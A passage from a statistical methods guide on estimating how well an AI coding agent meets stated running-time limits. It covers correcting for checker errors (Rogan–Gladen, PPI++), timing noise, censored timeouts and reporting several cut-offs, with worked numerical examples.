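Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). In the example, (0.59 − 0.1)/0.7 gives back 70% and (0.38 − 0.1)/0.7 gives back 40%.

The correction makes the estimate less precise, because it divides the random error in p by the same 0.7. The error rates are themselves estimates from checks on reference programs, which adds more uncertainty. With n programs, m₁ checks of compliant references and m₂ checks of violating ones, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

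[p(1 − p)/n + c²f(1 − f)/m₁ + (1 − c)²g(1 − g)/m₂]/(1 − f − g)².

This formula requires reference checks that are independent of the programs under test, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) notes. The next table applies the formula to the example, with 50 programs per version and 60 checks of each kind of reference.

| Estimate of the difference | Value | Standard error |
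|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 21 points | 9.8 points |
| Corrected, f and g known exactly | 30 points | 14.0 points |
| Corrected, f and g estimated once for both versions | 30 points | 14.2 points |
| Corrected, f and g estimated separately for each version | 30 points | 15.6 points |

The difference is about two standard errors in every row, so the correction improves the estimate of the response's size but doesn't make a response easier to detect.

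A corrected rate can be almost useless if it is based on too few reference checks. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) estimates the share of pregnant participants in a health study who had HIV. A rapid test was positive for 5.3% of them, and correcting for the test's errors lowers this to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty comes from the test's false positive rate, which was estimated from only 32 people without HIV.

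The experimenter can reduce this problem by dividing the checks unevenly between compliant and violating references. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) estimates both error rates from a small pilot, then divides the remaining checks to make the interval as narrow as possible. For the version with a true rate of 70%, the variance formula gives about three checks of compliant references for every check of a violating one.

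The method for calculating the interval also matters when samples are small. According to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, Rogan and Gladen's interval performs poorly because it relies on a normal approximation. Lee and colleagues improve on it by adding one correct and one wrong verdict to each set of reference checks before calculating the interval. Another option is the bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws both the programs and the reference checks at random and records how much the corrected rate changes.

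Sometimes the correction gives an impossible result. If g is 0.1 and only 8% of programs pass, the corrected compliance rate is −3%. In a second example from Cappelleri and Chambers, the correction turned 85 responders among 112 patients into 116.5. They raised the assumed detection rate from 74% to 76%, the lowest value that gives a possible answer. In a limit check, a result slightly below 0% or above 100% may be due to chance. A result far outside that range suggests that the reference programs don't resemble the agent's.

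### When error rates differ between prompt versions

In a limit check, f and g depend on how close the programs are to the limit, and stating the limit in the prompt may change how close they are. Suppose that when the prompt states 500 ms, the agent stops optimising as soon as its join is fast enough. If each run has 25 ms of noise and the verdict is based on the mean of five runs, a join that takes 494 ms fails 30% of the time. Compliant joins from the other prompt versions are mostly much faster and rarely fail.

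Let f be 0.30 for the version with the limit and 0.02 for the version without one, with g at 0.1 for both. If the true rates are again 70% and 40%, the checker reports

0.7 × 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 52% and 0.4 × 0.98 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 45%.

The same 30-point effect now looks like 7 points. Correcting both rates with the average f of 0.16 raises the estimate only to about 9 points, while correcting each rate with its own f recovers the full 30.

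Unequal errors can also produce a false difference in compliance. If the true rate is 70% for both versions and the other figures stay the same, the checker reports 52% with the limit and 72% without it, as if the limit had made the agent's code worse. The errors can also produce a false rise if the agent tries to meet the limit and narrowly misses. Suppose 40% of joins comply in both versions and f is 0.02, but the violating joins are just over 500 ms with the limit (g = 0.4) and far over 500 ms without it (g = 0.02). The checker then reports 63% with the limit and 40% without it. This 23-point rise in compliance is false, although the agent did write faster joins when given the limit.

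If the programs don't change, f and g can differ only because the measurements differ, for instance because one version ran on a slower machine. Randomizing the run order and doing A/A runs guard against that, but they can't prevent errors that depend on how far a program is from the limit.

*Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19* shows a similar problem in simulations. A test that detected infections at different rates in vaccinated and unvaccinated people could bias the estimated vaccine effect in either direction.

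Applying the same correction to different groups can make such an error worse. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had language models grade two smaller models' answers to exam questions. In biology, Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but one grader scored Gemma 12.7 points lower. Correcting both scores with the same error rates widened Gemma's deficit to 33 points, with a 95% interval well below zero. The grader was much worse at judging Gemma's answers, for which 1 − f − g was 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen's. Correcting each model's score with its own error rates gave a difference of −0.2 points, but the interval ran from −64 to +53.

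Fiedler recommends reporting 1 − f − g for each group, and the difference between the groups with its interval. A shared correction can mislead even when that interval includes zero. In mathematics, the two models were practically tied and the intervals for this difference included zero, but the shared correction put Gemma 9 points behind with the same grader.

A checker of running times has an advantage over a grader of exam answers, because it can find out almost exactly whether a program complies by timing it many more times. This makes another correction practical, based on a method called PPI++ that Fiedler found more reliable than the alternatives. For each prompt version, the checker picks a random subset of programs, measures them very precisely and calculates

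c = precise rate in the subset + λ × (quick rate in all programs − quick rate in the subset),

where λ is a weight chosen to minimise the variance. Suppose the quick check passes 52% of a version's 200 programs. It also passes 54% of a random 50, but 100 timings of each show that 70% of those 50 meet the limit. With λ at 1, the estimate is 70 + 52 − 54 = 68%. If the quick verdicts are poor, λ moves towards 0 and the estimate relies on the subset alone.

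### Noise, bias and strict rules

For the agent that ignores limits, 67% of joins run in under 500 ms. If the checker times each join once with 5% noise, about 1.4% of all the joins wrongly fail and about 1.4% wrongly pass, so the errors almost cancel and the reported rate stays at 67%. A machine that runs 10% slow changes the reported rate much more.

| How the checker reaches its verdict | Share reported under 500 ms |
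|---|---|
| One run | 67% |
| One run on a machine 10% slow | 60% |
| Fail if any of 5 runs is over | 63% |
| Fail if any of 10 runs is over | 61% |
| Fail if any of 30 runs is over | 60% |
| Pass if any of 5 runs is under | 71% |

The rules that fail a join if any run exceeds the limit have the same effect as a slow machine. With 5% noise, the slowest of 30 runs is typically about 10% above the true value, so the 30-run rule lowers compliance as much as the slow machine does.

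Since these rules get stricter with every extra run, all programs should get the same number of runs. If the checker spends 10 seconds on each program, a 250 ms join gets 40 runs and a 500 ms join gets only 20, so the test is stricter for the faster join.

A bias that affects all versions equally changes the difference between their pass rates less than it changes the rates themselves. For the agent that makes its joins 20% faster under the 500 ms limit, the true pass rates at 500 ms are 67% and 81%. On a machine that is 10% slow, they become 60% and 76%. The rates fall by 7 and 5 points, but the difference between them only changes from 14 points to 16.

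### Comparing running times directly

The experimenter can avoid most of these problems by analysing the times themselves. A simple model for one timing is

ln(time) = task effect + effect of the prompt version + program effect + noise.

The task effect accounts for some tasks taking longer than others. The program effect is how far one program is from the average for its task and prompt version. The effect of the prompt version is the response we want to estimate. Raising e to the power of this effect gives a ratio of times, so an effect of −0.22 means that the programs take 0.8 times as long.

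If every task has the same number of programs in each version, the experimenter can estimate the response without special software. They average the log timings of each program, then average the program means for each task and version. Within each task, they subtract one version's mean from the other's, and average these differences over tasks. The spread of the differences shows how much the response varies between tasks.

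The model uses no verdicts, so it doesn't need f or g to account for wrong ones. If a machine slows every program by 10%, the slowdown also cancels out, as it does in a speed-up score.

Running times also give a more precise estimate than verdicts. Suppose the experimenter has 50 joins per version and the limit makes them 20% faster. This effect is 2.2 standard errors from zero when measured in log times, but only 1.6 when measured in compliance rates at 500 ms, even if every verdict is correct. Matching the precision of the log times with compliance rates would take 1.8 times as many programs, or about nine times as many if the cut-off were 1,000 ms.

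### Programs that run out of time

When a checker stops a slow program, the elapsed time is only a lower bound on how long the program would have taken. Statisticians call such a running time right-censored.

Suppose the checker stops any program still running after 5 seconds. The median time is 3 seconds without a stated limit and 1.5 seconds with one, and the log times have a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. About 30% of the programs written without a stated limit time out, compared with 11% of those written with one. The true ratio of typical times is 2. If the checker records every timeout as exactly 5 seconds, the ratio of geometric means falls to 1.74. Leaving out the timeouts lowers it further, to 1.50, because this removes more of the slow programs from the group without a stated limit.

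ENAMEL, one of the four benchmarks that Le and colleagues re-examined, took this problem seriously. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *How Efficient is LLM-Generated Code?*, objected that earlier benchmarks used the cut-short times as if they were real, which made slow code look better than it was. On each set of inputs, ENAMEL gives a correct program the score

(T − t)/(T − t*),

where T is the time limit, t the program's longest time and t* the longest time of an expert's solution. Any program that reaches the limit scores zero. With a limit of 5 seconds and an expert time of 0.3 seconds, a join that takes 0.9 seconds scores 0.87. Joins that would take 6 seconds or 6 hours both score zero, so the score doesn't depend on the unknown time.

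This score works well for ranking models, but it depends on T and doesn't give a ratio of running times. Wrong programs also score zero, which can hide an agent's response to the limit.

To estimate the ratio, the experimenter can fit the log-time model with a separate term for timeouts. If μ is the expected log time of a program and σ its standard deviation, the model finds the values that make the observations most likely. A program that finishes in t seconds contributes the height of the bell curve at ln t, and one that the checker stops after 5 seconds contributes the chance of taking longer,

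1 − Φ((ln 5 − μ)/σ).

In the example, this analysis would recover the ratio of 2 on average. It assumes that the times of the stopped programs continue the same bell curve, which is false for an endless loop. The medians are a useful check because they don't need this assumption and stay correct as long as fewer than half the programs in each version time out. Here they also give 2. The share of timeouts should appear separately in the results.

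Qiu and colleagues get fewer uninformative timeouts by testing each program on several input sizes. A program that times out on the largest input may finish on a smaller one, and its running time on that input still shows how efficient it is.

### When a yes-or-no outcome is still needed

The agent's response to a limit can matter a great deal to the user yet barely change the average running time. In the lognormal example, 6.6% of the joins take between 500 and 550 ms when the prompt states no limit. Suppose that when the prompt states a 500 ms limit, the agent speeds up only these joins, to 490 ms. The compliance rate rises from 67% to 74%, but the geometric mean time falls by less than 0.5%. If anything over 500 ms makes the user's system fail, the compliance rate is the important measure.

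A small timing error can also hide this kind of response. On a machine that runs 3% slow, the trimmed joins measure about 505 ms, and the difference in compliance at 500 ms disappears.

A yes-or-no outcome also makes sense when the agent switches between two methods with very different running times, or when a hard memory cap kills a program before the checker can measure how much memory it needs. For a latency percentile, the outcome is already a share of slow requests.

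### Reporting several cut-offs together

Neither kind of analysis is enough by itself, so the experimenter should report both. Suppose an agent writes 100 joins with no stated time limit and 100 with a limit of 500 ms, and the checker runs each join five times and takes the mean time. The first table gives the share of joins with a mean time under each of several cut-offs.

| Cut-off | No limit stated | 500 ms stated | Difference |
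|---|---|---|---|
| 250 ms | 17% | 17% | 0 points |
| 400 ms | 50% | 52% | 2 points |
| 475 ms | 63% | 68% | 5 points |
| 500 ms | 67% | 80% | 13 points |
| 525 ms | 71% | 90% | 19 points |
| 550 ms | 74% | 91% | 17 points |
| 1,000 ms | 97% | 98% | 1 point |

The difference is largest just above the stated limit and disappears at 250 ms, so the agent has mainly brought slow joins down to around 500 ms. The difference is 6 points larger at 525 ms than at 500 ms, probably because noise pushes the measured times of some joins from just under the limit to over it.

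With so many cut-offs, the experimenter could easily pick the one with the most impressive difference. The experimenter should therefore choose the main comparison, here the one at 500 ms, before measuring. For several main comparisons, Budanaz and colleagues use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which tightens the significance threshold so that on average at most 5% of the reported effects are false.

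The second table adds the three-way verdicts and the corrected estimates for the 500 ms limit. For each version, the error rates come from 60 checks of compliant reference programs and 60 checks of violating ones. These programs were chosen to be about as close to the limit as that version's joins.

| Result | No limit stated | 500 ms stated | Difference or ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets | 65 | 69 | |
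| Undecided | 5 | 20 | |
| Breaks | 30 | 11 | |
| Possible compliance rate | 65% to 70% | 69% to 89% | −1 to 24 points |
| Estimated f and g | 0.02 and 0.04 | 0.09 and 0.12 | |
| Corrected compliance rate | 67% | 86% | 19 points (95% interval 3 to 35) |
| Ratio of geometric mean times | | | 0.93 (95% interval 0.81 to 1.07) |

The corrected rates suggest that the stated limit raised compliance. The undecided joins are the main source of uncertainty, since the possible rates alone are consistent with the limit having no effect on compliance. The running times don't show whether the joins became faster on average.

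The checker can test the corrected rates by timing the undecided joins again. If those rates and the "meets" and "breaks" verdicts are right, about 2 of the 5 undecided joins in the first group and 17 of the 20 in the second should meet the limit. Forty more timings of each undecided join would take 1,000 runs and settle the verdict for most of those that are more than about 6 ms above or below the limit.
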